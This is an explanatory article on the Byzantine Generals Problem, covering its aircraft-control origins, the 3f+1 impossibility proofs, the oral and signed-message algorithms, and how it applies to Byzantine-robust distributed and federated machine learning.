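# The Byzantine Generals Problem and fault-tolerant distributed machine learning

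## What is the Byzantine Generals Problem, and where does it arise in distributed training?

In distributed computing, the Byzantine Generals Problem is how to get a group of machines to reach a common decision by exchanging messages when some of them may behave arbitrarily, including by sending conflicting messages to different machines. Researchers at SRI International encountered it in the 1970s while designing computers to fly aircraft, and Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) gave it its present form and name in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. It also arises in machine learning, where many machines often train one model together and a few faulty or hostile ones can spoil the result.

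### The generals and their two conditions

Several divisions of the Byzantine army camp outside an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger. Each of them observes the enemy, and together they must settle on a plan, say attack or retreat. Some of them may be traitors who want to prevent this. Lamport and colleagues ask for an algorithm that the loyal generals follow, and that the traitors may ignore as they please, with two guarantees:

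- Condition A: all loyal generals decide on the same plan.
- Condition B: a few traitors cannot bring the loyal generals to adopt a bad plan.

Condition A is easy to satisfy on its own, since the generals could agree beforehand to retreat whatever anyone reported. Condition B is meant to ensure that the plan is also reasonable, but it is hard to make precise because that would require defining a bad plan. Lamport and colleagues do not attempt a definition and instead consider how the generals decide. Each general i sends his observation, v(i), to all the others, and every general then combines the n values v(1), …, v(n) into a plan. Condition A holds if all loyal generals apply the same method to the same values. Condition B holds if the method is robust. For a choice between two plans, a majority vote is sufficient, because a few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals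 are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan can be called bad.

The difficulty is getting the same values to every general. Suppose there are five generals, of whom two are loyal and favour attack, two are loyal and favour retreat, and one is a traitor. The traitor sends "attack" to the first pair and "retreat" to the second. Each loyal general then counts three votes to two for the plan he already preferred, so half of the loyal army attacks alone.

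So any two loyal generals must use the same value for v(i), whether or not general i is loyal. They can't rely only on what general i tells them directly, since he may have sent different values to different generals, so they have to compare the values they received. But this lets a traitor misreport what a loyal general said. The generals therefore need a second condition, that if general i is loyal, every loyal general must use the value he sent. Without it, traitors might leave everyone with a list of "retreat" even though every loyal general had sent "attack".

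Both requirements concern a single sender, so Lamport and colleagues shrink the problem to one commanding general who sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants. They call the following two the interactive consistency conditions:

- IC1: all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- IC2: if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

When the commander is loyal, IC1 follows from IC2. When he is a traitor, IC2 does not apply, and the loyal lieutenants satisfy IC1 by all following the same order, whatever it is. The commander is just whichever general is reporting his value. To solve the original problem, the generals run the procedure n times, each taking a turn as commander with the order "use v(i) as my value". If the messages are unsigned, this can work only when more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals.

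### Origins in aircraft control

The problem predates the story about generals. In 1973, according to SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance*, NASA asked SRI to build an experimental computer that could control an aircraft's safety-critical functions. NASA was studying planes that would save fuel by flying with much smaller stability margins, so safe flight would depend on the computers' output. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes the resulting design, in which several ordinary processors run the same task and then vote on the result, typically two out of three.

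The problem appeared when the processors had to keep their clocks synchronized. In the traditional method, each of three clocks reads the other two and sets itself to the median of the three values. If one clock is faulty, the median is still either a good clock's value or a value between two good ones, but the method works only if both good clocks read the same value from the faulty one. A degraded pulse can violate this condition because two detectors may register it at slightly different moments. Suppose that clock A ticks slightly before clock B, and that the faulty clock C seems to tick just before A when A reads it and just after B when B reads it. Each good clock's own value is then the median, so neither clock is corrected and the two drift apart.

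Wensley and colleagues did not rule out a fault with such precise timing, though they granted that it could seem "unrealistically malicious". They would exclude only behaviour that they could prove to be sufficiently improbable, and they could not assign this fault a probability.

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) states the problem without using generals or the word "Byzantine". Each of n isolated processors holds a private value, such as a clock time or a sensor reading. Every honest processor must compute the same list of n values, in which the entry for each honest processor is its true private value. The entries for faulty processors may be anything, and the honest processors don't need to find out which ones are faulty. In a later note on this paper, Lamport recalls that people had generally assumed three processors could tolerate one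 fault. He adds that he often gets unfair credit for inventing the problem, because people working on the aircraft project had formulated it before he came to SRI, though he had run into such faults independently.

In his note on the 1982 paper, Lamport explains how he chose the name. He writes that Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem had received far more attention than it deserved, and that its popularity had taught him the value of a story. He took the generals from an older puzzle about two generals whose messengers may never arrive. He first made them Albanian, because Albania was then a closed country and he wanted a nationality that would offend no reader. Jack Goldberg, a colleague at SRI, objected that there were Albanians outside Albania and that the country might one day open up. Lamport then thought of "Byzantine". He says his main reason for writing the 1982 paper was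 to attach the new name to the problem.

### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

Schneider observed in *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984) that most designers of fault-tolerant systems assumed failures much milder than Byzantine ones. Their protocols relied on what he calls a fail-stop processor, or an equivalent. Such a processor halts before any other processor can see an erroneous result, the others can detect that it has halted, and they can still read part of its storage. If a job needs N fail-stop processors, N + f of them can tolerate f failures, because the survivors take over the work of those that stopped. Schneider added that most real processors are not even good approximations of this ideal.

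A machine with a crash fault stops. A Byzantine machine may do anything, including stopping, sending garbage, working correctly for a month before sending false messages, or coordinating those messages with other machines. An honest machine follows the protocol. Byzantine behaviour does not require malice. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a wire with a marginal voltage, which one processor reads as 0 and another as 1, so wiring every processor to the same input does not guarantee that they all read the same value.

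The Byzantine Generals Problem is hard mainly because a faulty machine can send conflicting messages. If it had to send the same false value to everyone, all honest machines would hold the same list of values, apply the same rule to it and reach the same decision. The false value might make that decision a poor one, but the machines would still agree. If the faulty machine can send 0 to one receiver and 1 to another, the honest machines hold different lists. Comparing messages does not easily resolve the difference, because when another machine reports "it told me 0", that report may also be false. A machine that crashes halfway through sending can leave one receiver with a message and another without, but it cannot leave them with contradictory ones.

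How much harm a lying machine can do depends on the kind of messages used and on their timing. The receiver of an oral message knows who sent it but cannot use it to prove anything to a third party. Anyone can verify the origin of a signed message and no one can forge it, so a relayed copy counts as evidence. A system is synchronous if message delay has a known upper bound, so a receiver that has waited long enough can conclude that no message was coming. It is asynchronous if there is no such bound, in which case a receiver cannot tell a slow honest machine from a crashed one.

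### How many machines train one model

A machine-learning model has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The loss measures how badly the model does on data with its current parameters. When fitting a line to points, for example, the loss can be half the squared difference between the predicted and observed values. The gradient is the vector of rates at which the loss changes with each parameter. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, which lowers the loss. Computing the gradient on all the data at every step would take too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it each time from a small random sample.

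Large datasets and large models make it attractive to spread this work over many machines. In the arrangement that Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) take as typical in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, n workers compute gradients and one further machine, the parameter server, combines them. Training proceeds in synchronous rounds. In round t the server sends the current parameters, xₜ, to all workers. Each honest worker i draws a sample from its share of the data, computes an estimate Vᵢ of the gradient at xₜ, and sends it back. The server applies an aggregation rule F, a function that turns the n received vectors into one, and updates the model:

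xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ)

Here γₜ is a small positive number that sets the step size, and F is usually the mean. If a worker sends nothing in time, the server uses a vector of zeros for that worker.

The workers need not be in one data centre. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) considers federated learning, a scheme that Google was then testing in its phone keyboard. The workers are people's own devices, and the training data never leaves them. Keeping the data there is meant to protect privacy, but it also means the server's operator cannot inspect the data behind a reported gradient, and outsiders can easily reprogram the devices and take full control of them. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) still describes essentially the same training round, but calls the workers "clients".

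Machines can also train as peers, without a server. Each peer keeps its own copy of the model, exchanges vectors with the others and combines what it receives. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) explains that the peers have to agree on similar vectors for the training to converge. Making them agree on exactly the same vector takes a lot of resources.

### Generals as workers

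A worker's gradient corresponds to a general's observation, the aggregation rule to the method of combining observations, and the updated model to the plan. The analogy is close for peers, since each must gather vectors from all the others and a Byzantine peer can send a different vector to each. The parameter server has no counterpart in the story. It would be a commander-in-chief, known by all to be loyal, who receives every general's report and then announces the plan. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server is reliable, and note that it could be replicated with classical techniques to avoid depending on a single machine.

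Researchers assume that up to f of the n workers are traitors, or Byzantine workers. These workers collude, and they know the aggregation rule and the vectors that the honest workers send, so in effect they choose their own vectors last. Chen and colleagues assume even stronger attackers, who know all the data in the system, the programs on every machine and the random bits that the server draws, and who may take over a different set of workers in each round. However, these attackers cannot corrupt the data stored on the workers, and the server knows f.

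Later work has kept this model of the attacker. *ProDiGy* (2025), a proposed defence for federated learning, adopts it as the strongest adversarial model, and *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) assumes that Byzantine workers can see everything sent between the honest workers and the server. Few real attackers could see that much. The argument for assuming it anyway is the one the aircraft designers made, that a guarantee against the worst behaviour also covers weaker attackers and accidents.

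The analogy is also imperfect because a general's observation is a single word. He can repeat it exactly to each colleague, each colleague can pass it on unchanged, and all loyal generals who favour attack send the same word. Lamport and colleagues rely on a similar fact when they discuss real computers. Voting among processors works because honest processors with the same input produce the same output, so a different output indicates a fault.

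Honest workers do not match in this way, because they draw different samples and their estimates scatter around the true gradient. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) makes the usual assumption that each honest estimate is correct on average and has bounded variance. Each estimate is a vector of millions of real numbers, so two honest workers will almost never send the same one. A majority vote therefore doesn't work, and a false vector can go undetected if it deviates no more than the honest ones do. The problem is worse when workers hold different kinds of data, because then even their exact gradients differ. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) calls it a significant shortcoming of most existing robust rules that they perform worse when gradients vary considerably between devices.

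The aircraft engineers' sensors produced slightly different readings all the time. Pease and colleagues handled these differences in two stages. The processors first obtain identical lists, and then each applies an averaging or filtering function to its list, "according to the needs of the application". The paper is about the first stage and leaves the choice of function open.

The two stages correspond to two goals. Agreement (condition A) means that all honest machines end with the same decision. Robustness (condition B) means that a few Byzantine machines cannot force a bad one. A trusted server ensures agreement, because it computes one update from one list and sends the same model to every machine, but it does not by itself ensure robustness. For example, if a model has a single parameter, four honest workers report gradients of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and a fifth worker reports −100,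 the server that averages them gets −18.4. All the honest workers receive the same new model, but the server has moved the parameter in the wrong direction, about nine times as far as the honest gradients would have moved it in the right one. Without a server, the fifth machine could report −100 to two of its peers and 2.0 to the other two, and the honest machines would end up with different models.

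## Why must more than two-thirds of the generals be loyal?

With oral messages, one traitor among three generals can defeat any procedure the other two follow. It follows that 3f generals cannot cope with f traitors, because any method that let them do so could be turned into a method for three generals and one traitor. Lamport and colleagues give an algorithm that works with one more general, 3f + 1 in all.

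### Three generals and one traitor

Suppose a commander can order two lieutenants only to attack or to retreat. In the first case, the commander is loyal and orders both to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the commander said "retreat". Lieutenant 1 now has conflicting messages, but IC2, the condition that loyal lieutenants obey a loyal commander, requires him to attack.

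Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 is loyal this time, and reports that the commander said "retreat". Lieutenant 1 has received the same two messages as before. He can't tell which situation he is in, so he has to do the same thing in both, which is to attack.

Lieutenant 2 faces the reverse situation. The commander has ordered him to retreat, but Lieutenant 1 tells him that the commander said "attack". He would have received the same two messages if a loyal commander had ordered a retreat and Lieutenant 1 had lied about it. IC2 would then require him to retreat, so he must retreat here too. One loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats, which violates IC1, the condition that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.

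*Agreement Protocols*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, describes the same problem in terms of ties. A lieutenant with two conflicting messages must break the tie, and because the commander may be loyal, he must break it in the commander's favour. But then a traitorous commander can split the lieutenants by giving them different orders. Roughgarden (2021) explains in his lecture notes that an honest machine may be able to work out that one of the other two is lying, but not which one, since either could be framing the other.

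Lamport and colleagues present the argument with the two lieutenants, then advise the reader to be "very suspicious" of it. They had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and they knew of no area of computer science or mathematics where informal reasoning was more likely to lead to errors. The argument is weak because it covers only one exchange of reports. The lieutenants could keep asking each other what they had said earlier and to whom, and a traitor might eventually contradict himself. The informal argument assumes that he can always keep his story straight, but a proof has to show this for any algorithm the loyal generals use, however long they run it.

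Pease and colleagues had already supplied such a proof in 1980. They describe a complete exchange of messages as a function that assigns a value to every possible chain of reports, for example to what B told A that C had told B. They then construct three exchanges among machines A, B and C:

- C is honest and has the value 1, while B is faulty.
- C is honest and has the value 2, while A is faulty.
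- C is faulty, and both A and B are honest.

The false reports make A hear the same things when C is faulty as when C honestly holds 1, and make B hear the same things as when C honestly holds 2. So when C is faulty, A has to record 1 as C's value and B has to record 2. The chains of reports can have any length, so the result holds even if the machines exchange messages for ever.

### Six machines in a ring

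The 1980 proof constructs the traitor's lies chain by chain. *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) instead uses the protocol itself to generate them. *Byzantine Agreement is Impossible for n≤3f* (2019), a post on the distributed computing research blog Decentralized Thoughts, gives a modern account of the 1986 proof.

The proof uses a version of the problem without a commander. Each machine starts with an input of 0 or 1, and all honest machines must output the same value. If all honest machines have the same input, they must output that input, a requirement known as validity. A method that solves the version with a commander would also solve this one. The three machines could take turns as commander, each sending its input, after which the honest ones would hold the same list of three values and could each output the majority. If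 the two honest machines had the same input, that input would be the majority. So if three machines cannot solve the version without a commander, they cannot solve the version with one either.

Suppose a protocol works for three machines A, B and C when any one of them may be Byzantine. Make two copies of each machine, and connect the six copies in a ring in the order A, B, C, A′, B′, C′. Give A, B and C the input 1, and give A′, B′ and C′ the input 0. Every copy then runs its normal program.

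Each copy has two neighbours, and they are of the two kinds it expects. A, for instance, exchanges messages with B on one side and with C′ on the other, and treats C′ as if it were C. Nothing in its messages shows that it belongs to a ring of six and not to a group of three. The ring as a whole doesn't solve any useful problem. But any two neighbours in it are in the position of two honest machines in a real group of three, whose Byzantine third member privately runs the programs of the other four copies and passes their messages on. Three of these pairs give the contradiction:

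- B and C are neighbours, and both have input 1. This is a group in which machine A is Byzantine. By validity, C must output 1.
- A′ and B′ are neighbours, and both have input 0. This is a group in which machine C is Byzantine. By validity, A′ must output 0.
- C and A′ are neighbours, with inputs 1 and 0. This is a group in which machine B is Byzantine. Both are honest, so they must output the same value.

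All three descriptions apply to the same run of the ring, so C and A′ each have only one set of messages and one output. C therefore outputs 1 and A′ outputs 0, but the third description requires them to agree. This is a contradiction, so no such protocol can exist.

This closes the gap in the informal argument. The Byzantine machine runs honest programs on the wrong inputs, so it never has to construct false messages to fit its earlier ones. This works for any protocol and any number of rounds. However, the machine must be able to imitate the other machines, which is why signed messages change the result.

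Decentralized Thoughts' *Crusader Agreement with ≤1/3 Error is Impossible for n≤3f* (2021) shows that more than two-thirds of the machines must be honest even if they toss coins so that the traitor cannot predict what they will do. It credits the idea to unpublished work by Yao and Karlin. Suppose the protocol may break each of its requirements with some probability ε below one third. In the ring, C then outputs 1 with probability at least 1 − ε, and A′ outputs 0 with probability at least 1 − ε. Both happen with probability at least 1 − 2ε, which is more than one third, so C and A′ disagree more often than the protocol is allowed to fail.

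The same post also describes a weaker task called crusader agreement, which goes back to Danny Dolev. A machine may output "no decision", but one honest machine may not output 0 while another outputs 1. The validity condition is unchanged. When n is greater than 3f, this task is much easier, since the machines can finish in a constant number of rounds however large f is. But it is still impossible for three machines and one traitor, because C and A′ produce the forbidden outcome.

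### From three generals to 3f

To extend the result, Lamport and colleagues suppose that someone has a solution for an army of 3f generals or fewer that copes with f traitors. They call the members of this army Albanian generals, to keep them apart from three Byzantine generals who are going to use the solution. (Lamport's first choice of nationality thus survives in the proof.)

The three Byzantine generals divide the Albanians among themselves, and each simulates about a third of them, at most f. The Byzantine commander simulates the Albanian commander and up to f − 1 Albanian lieutenants. Each Byzantine lieutenant simulates up to f Albanian lieutenants. When one Albanian has to send a message to another, the Byzantine general simulating the sender sends it to the one simulating the recipient, or just records it if he simulates both.

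One of the three Byzantine generals may be a traitor. He can make all the Albanians he simulates act as traitors, but there are at most f of them, and the Albanian solution copes with f traitors. So IC1 and IC2 hold for the Albanians whom the loyal Byzantine generals simulate. By IC1, all the Albanian lieutenants whom a loyal Byzantine lieutenant simulates obey the same order, which he adopts as his own. If both Byzantine lieutenants are loyal, all their Albanians obey one order, and so do they. If the Byzantine commander is loyal, so is the Albanian commander he simulates, and by IC2 every loyal Byzantine lieutenant obeys the commander's order. The Albanian solution would therefore let three Byzantine generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible, so no such solution exists.

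Having exactly two-thirds of the generals loyal is not enough. Six generals with two traitors, for example, can fail even though four are loyal, because they are no better off than three generals, one of them a traitor, who each act as two. Four, five or six generals can tolerate one traitor, but tolerating two requires at least seven.

### Agreeing only approximately

Perhaps the generals make things hard for themselves by insisting on exactly the same decision. For machines that share clock readings or gradients, values that are nearly the same might be good enough. Lamport and colleagues test this idea by having the commander order a time of attack, with two relaxed conditions:

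- IC1′: all loyal lieutenants attack within ten minutes of one another.
- IC2′: if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant attacks within ten minutes of the time he ordered.

(The orders go out the day before, so delays in delivering them do not matter.)

Suppose that three generals could meet these conditions in spite of one traitor. They could then use the method to send an exact order as well. The commander orders the time 1:00 when he means "attack" and 2:00 when he means "retreat". Each lieutenant obtains a time from the approximate method and proceeds as follows:

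1. If his time is 1:10 or earlier, he attacks. If it is 1:50 or later, he retreats. If it falls in between, he goes on to the second step.
2. He asks the other lieutenant what he decided in the first step, and does the same. If the other lieutenant did not reach a decision either, he retreats.

If the commander is loyal, IC2′ puts every loyal lieutenant within ten minutes of 1:00 or of 2:00, so each makes the right decision in the first step. If the commander is the traitor, both lieutenants are loyal, so their times differ by at most ten minutes. They cannot reach opposite decisions in the first step, because 1:10 and 1:50 are forty minutes apart. If only one of them reaches a decision in that step, the other copies it, and if neither does, both retreat.

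In the second step, a loyal lieutenant can safely rely on the other lieutenant's word. He reaches this step only if the commander is the traitor, so the other lieutenant is telling the truth.

The three generals would then have solved the exact problem, so the approximate method cannot exist. The construction works for any tolerance, not just ten minutes, if the commander can choose two times that differ by more than triple the tolerance. Lamport and colleagues leave the extension to larger armies to the reader, but it uses the same simulation as before. Each Byzantine lieutenant can adopt the attack time of any one of his Albanians, since all the loyal ones are within ten minutes of each other. Approximate agreement therefore also requires at least 3f + 1 generals, and a related limit applies to peers that try to bring their gradient vectors close together without a server.

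### An algorithm for 3f + 1 generals

Lamport and colleagues show that 3f + 1 generals are enough to cope with f traitors. Their algorithm is called OM(m), for "oral message", where m is the number of times the lieutenants relay the commander's order. An army runs OM(f) to cope with f traitors. The algorithm relies on three properties of oral messages: the messenger system delivers every message correctly, the receiver knows who sent it, and he can tell when an expected message has not come. The first two stop a traitor from interfering when two other generals communicate. The third stops him from blocking the decision by staying silent, because a lieutenant who receives nothing acts as if he had received "retreat".

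The simplest case is OM(0), which is safe only if there are no traitors:

1. The commander sends his order to every lieutenant.
2. Each lieutenant uses the order he receives, or "retreat" if he receives none.

For m greater than 0, the lieutenants check with one another what the commander told them, and they use the next smaller version of the algorithm to do it:

1. The commander sends his order to every lieutenant.
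2. Each lieutenant takes the order he received and sends it to the other n − 2 lieutenants, acting as the commander in OM(m − 1).
3. Each lieutenant now has n − 1 values, one that he received from the commander himself and one from each of the other lieutenants. He uses the majority of these values, or "retreat" if there is no majority.

If the orders can be ranked, as times can, the lieutenants can use the median in the last step instead of the majority. This works because the proof requires only that the result be v whenever more than half of the values are v.

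With four generals and one traitor, the army runs OM(1). Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, and Lieutenant 3 is the traitor. All three lieutenants receive "attack". Lieutenant 1 relays this truthfully, but Lieutenant 3 claims to have heard "retreat". Lieutenant 2 then has "attack" from the commander and Lieutenant 1, and "retreat" from Lieutenant 3, so he attacks. Lieutenant 1 has the same two-to-one majority and also attacks. In the army of three, a lieutenant in this position had one "attack" and one "retreat", and the fourth general's message breaks that tie.

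If the commander is the traitor, he might tell Lieutenant 1 to attack, tell Lieutenant 2 to retreat and send nothing to Lieutenant 3, who therefore records "retreat". The lieutenants are all loyal and accurately report what they recorded to each other. Each ends up with the same three values, "attack", "retreat" and "retreat", and so retreats. Any other three values would also have led them all to the same decision.

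The lieutenants agree on what to do, but they do not all learn who the traitor is. Lieutenant 1 can work out that it is the commander, because both of his colleagues contradict the order he received, and they can't both be lying if there is only one traitor. Lieutenant 2 can't tell, because he has an order to retreat, one report that confirms it and one that does not. He would see the same if the commander were loyal and Lieutenant 1 had lied.

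### Why the recursion works

The Florida State University notes describe an apparent flaw in the algorithm. OM(f) copes with f traitors by calling OM(f − 1), which should cope with only f − 1. This is fine if the commander is a traitor, because he takes no part in the relaying and at most f − 1 traitors remain. If he is loyal, however, all f traitors may be among the lieutenants, so OM(f − 1) must handle one traitor too many.

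The algorithm works because a loyal commander makes the task easier. The lieutenants then only have to arrive at the order he sent, which takes fewer loyal generals than agreeing on an order when the commander is a traitor. Lamport and colleagues state this as a lemma: OM(m) satisfies IC2 if there are at most k traitors and more than 2k + m generals in all.

The proof of the lemma is by induction on m. For m = 0, a loyal commander sends his order to everyone, the messengers deliver it, and the loyal lieutenants use it. For larger m, suppose the lemma holds for m − 1. The loyal commander sends v to his n − 1 lieutenants, and each loyal lieutenant relays v with OM(m − 1) among those n − 1 generals. Since n is greater than 2k + m, n − 1 is greater than 2k + (m − 1), so the lemma applies to the relaying. Every loyal lieutenant therefore obtains v from every other loyal lieutenant. Since n − 1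 is also greater than 2k, the loyal lieutenants outnumber the traitors, so most of the values on each loyal lieutenant's list are v.

In 2k + m, the 2k ensures that the loyal lieutenants are still a majority at the final vote, and the m allows for the one general who drops out at each level of relaying.

The main theorem is that OM(f) satisfies both conditions if there are more than 3f generals and at most f traitors. The proof is again by induction, with separate cases for a loyal commander and a traitorous one.

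With k and m both set to f, the lemma requires more than 3f generals. The army has that many, so if the commander is loyal, IC2 holds and IC1 follows from it.

If the commander is a traitor, at most f − 1 of the lieutenants are traitors. There are more than 3f − 1 lieutenants, which is more than 3(f − 1), so by the induction hypothesis OM(f − 1) satisfies both conditions when the lieutenants relay their values. Any two loyal lieutenants therefore obtain the same value for each lieutenant j, even if j is a traitor who sends them different values. Since they have the same list of values, they compute the same majority, so IC1 holds.

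The case of seven generals and two traitors shows why the proof needs the lemma. If the commander is loyal, two of the six lieutenants who relay his order with OM(1) are traitors. Six generals cannot guarantee full agreement with two traitors among them, so the loyal lieutenants may end up with different values for what the traitors claim to have heard. But the lemma applies because six is more than 2 × 2 + 1, so every loyal lieutenant obtains the correct value from each of the four loyal lieutenants. These four values are a majority of the six and decide the vote, whatever the other two are. If the commander is a traitor, only one of the six lieutenants is a traitor, and OM(1) ensures that the loyal lieutenants agree on every value.

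### Rounds and messages

OM(f) takes f + 1 rounds, one in which the commander sends his order and f in which the lieutenants relay it. Fischer and Lynch proved that no algorithm can guarantee agreement in fewer rounds. The number of messages is a more serious problem. The commander sends n − 1 messages. Each of the n − 1 lieutenants then sends his value to n − 2 others, each of whom must relay what he heard to n − 3 others, and so on. In the third round, a lieutenant sends messages such as "Lieutenant 4 told me that the commander told him to attack", and every message has to carry the numbers of the lieutenants it has passed through so that the receiver can tell it from the rest.

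Lamport and colleagues put the cost at up to (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) messages. This product counts the last round only. Adding up all the rounds, for the smallest army that can cope with each number of traitors, gives these totals:

| Traitors f | Generals n | Messages in each round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 + 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 + 30 + 120 | 156 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 + 72 + 504 + 3,024 | 3,609 |

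Sending a single general's order would take 108,384 messages in an army of 13 generals, four of them traitors. An army of ten would need 36,090 messages for all its generals to report their observations.

The generals can combine several reports into one message, which reduces the number of messages but not the amount of information in them. Lamport and colleagues suspected that any solution would still require a lot of communication. In the same year, *An Efficient Algorithm for Byzantine Agreement without Authentication* (Dolev, Fischer and colleagues, 1982) presented an algorithm that requires much less. It also works without signatures for any n of 3f + 1 or more, but the amount of communication grows only as a polynomial in n and f. For n = 3f + 1, the number of bits the machines send grows no faster than f³ log f.

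Their algorithm lets one machine, the transmitter, send a single bit to all the others. If its bit is 1, it sends everyone a star, and if its bit is 0, it sends nothing. A machine that receives this star sends out a star of its own. The machines also tell one another the names of those that have sent them stars. Two thresholds determine how far an honest machine trusts such a report:

- If f + 1 machines report a star from machine r, at least one of them is honest, so the machine repeats the report.
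- If 2f + 1 machines report it, at least f + 1 of them are honest. Those f + 1 have told everyone else too, so the machine treats r's star as confirmed.

A machine that has confirmed 2f + 1 stars decides on 1, and a machine that has not done so by the end decides on 0. An army of 3f + 1 machines has at least 2f + 1 honest ones, so they can reach the higher threshold without help from the traitors.

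A machine that did not hear from the transmitter directly can still send its own star once it has confirmed enough stars from other machines. At first f + 1 are enough, but after the fourth round the requirement rises by one every two rounds. This prevents the traitors from withholding their support until the last moment and then convincing some honest machines too late for the others to find out.

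The algorithm of Dolev and colleagues reduces communication by changing the form of the messages. In OM(f), a message describes a whole chain of lieutenants, and the number of possible chains grows very quickly with f. In the newer algorithm, a message is either a star or the name of one machine, and an honest machine sends each of these only once. The algorithm is slower, taking 2f + 3 rounds where OM(f) takes f + 1. With three traitors, it takes nine rounds instead of four. The best earlier polynomial algorithm without signatures took 4f + 4 rounds, and in 1982 Dolev and colleagues did not know whether a polynomial algorithm could use fewer than 2f + 3.

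Bar-Noy, Dolev and colleagues (1990) later explored this trade-off between time and communication in *Shifting Gears*. They simplified the original exponential algorithm and then let the machines switch algorithms partway through, which yields a range of compromises between the number of rounds and the length of the messages. Textbook algorithms are now fairly simple. *Consensus*, a chapter of course material from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, presents one called Phase King, which tolerates any f below n/3 and takes a number of rounds proportional to f.

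In all of these algorithms, someone has to choose f before the machines start. Dolev and colleagues point out that if more than f machines are faulty, the honest ones may fail to agree without any of them noticing. They regard this as inherent in Byzantine faults, since the honest machines generally cannot tell whether a transmitter sent conflicting values or faulty machines made up all the evidence against it.

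## Which assumptions raise or lower the two-thirds requirement?

The requirement of 3f + 1 generals to tolerate f traitors applies when the generals send oral messages and know the longest a messenger can take. If they can sign their messages, a commander can get the same order to all the loyal lieutenants regardless of the number of traitors, although a vote among the generals still needs a loyal majority. If they don't know how long a messenger can take, the requirement returns to 3f + 1 even with signatures, and a deterministic procedure may never reach a decision if even one general might drop out.

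### Signed messages

With oral messages, a traitor succeeds by misreporting what another general told him. Lamport and colleagues prevent this by letting the generals sign their messages. Only the loyal generals' signatures must be unforgeable, so traitors can forge one another's signatures.

The signed-message algorithm, SM(m), copes with up to m traitors. Each lieutenant keeps a set, initially empty, of the orders he has seen with the commander's signature.

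1. The commander signs his order and sends it to every lieutenant.
2. A lieutenant who receives a properly signed order that is not yet in his set adds it. If fewer than m lieutenants have signed the message, he also signs it and sends it to every lieutenant who has not.
3. When no more messages can arrive, each lieutenant applies a fixed rule to his set to choose an order.

The rule can be anything that gives v for a set containing only v, and "retreat" for an empty set. For example, the lieutenants could obey the order if the set contains exactly one, and otherwise retreat.

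With signed messages, three generals can use SM(1) to cope with one traitor, which they couldn't do without signatures. Suppose the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Each lieutenant passes on the order he received, so both end up with the set {attack, retreat}, apply the same rule to it and do the same thing. They also know the commander is the traitor, because only he could have signed both orders. Now suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor. Lieutenant 2 can't forge a signed order to retreat, so he can only pass on the real order or keep quiet, and Lieutenant 1 attacks either way.

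The general proof is short. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant receives his order in the first round, and no other order can carry his signature. Each loyal lieutenant's set therefore contains only that order, and IC2 holds. If the commander is a traitor, the loyal lieutenants must all end up with the same set. Suppose that a loyal lieutenant i adds the order v. Any other loyal lieutenant j also obtains v, for one of these reasons:

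- j has already signed the message, so he has seen v.
- Fewer than m lieutenants have signed it, so i signs it and sends it to j.
- m lieutenants have signed it. Since the commander is one of the traitors, at most m − 1 lieutenants are traitors, so at least one signer is loyal. He sent v to j when he first received it.

The proof for signed messages does not depend on the total number of generals. With m traitors and fewer than m + 2 generals, the problem is trivial because there may be only one loyal general, who has nobody to agree with. The ring argument for oral messages fails when messages are signed because the Byzantine machine cannot sign for the machines it imitates.

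A signature is just data, which a faulty machine could produce by chance, so Lamport and colleagues require only that forgery be very improbable. A simple scheme protects against random faults. If messages are numbers smaller than P, a power of two, machine i can sign M by multiplying it by a secret odd number Kᵢ and keeping the remainder after division by P. The other machines check the result with the inverse of Kᵢ. A machine that malfunctions without Kᵢ in its memory has about one chance in P of producing the right signature. A malicious machine could work out Kᵢ from the inverse, so protecting against malice requires real cryptography. The generals must also avoid signing the same message twice, because a traitor can reuse any signature he has seen, so a commander who sends a series of orders should number them.

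### Why f + 1 rounds are necessary

SM(f) takes f + 1 rounds, the same as OM(f). To see why it can't stop after f, suppose that the traitors are the commander and f − 1 of the lieutenants. The commander sends nothing to the loyal lieutenants but gives one traitor a signed order to attack. The traitors pass it among themselves, one per round, each adding his signature. In round f the last of them shows it to a single loyal lieutenant. If the algorithm ended there, he would attack and the others would retreat. With one more round, he can tell them about the order. The traitors can't do the same thing in round f + 1, because a message that arrives then must have f + 1 signatures, and at least one must be from a loyal general.

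Dolev and Strong (1982) proved in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee agreement in f rounds if n is greater than f + 1. This result is relevant here only to SM(f). It extends Fischer and Lynch's earlier proof for unsigned messages to any kind of message.

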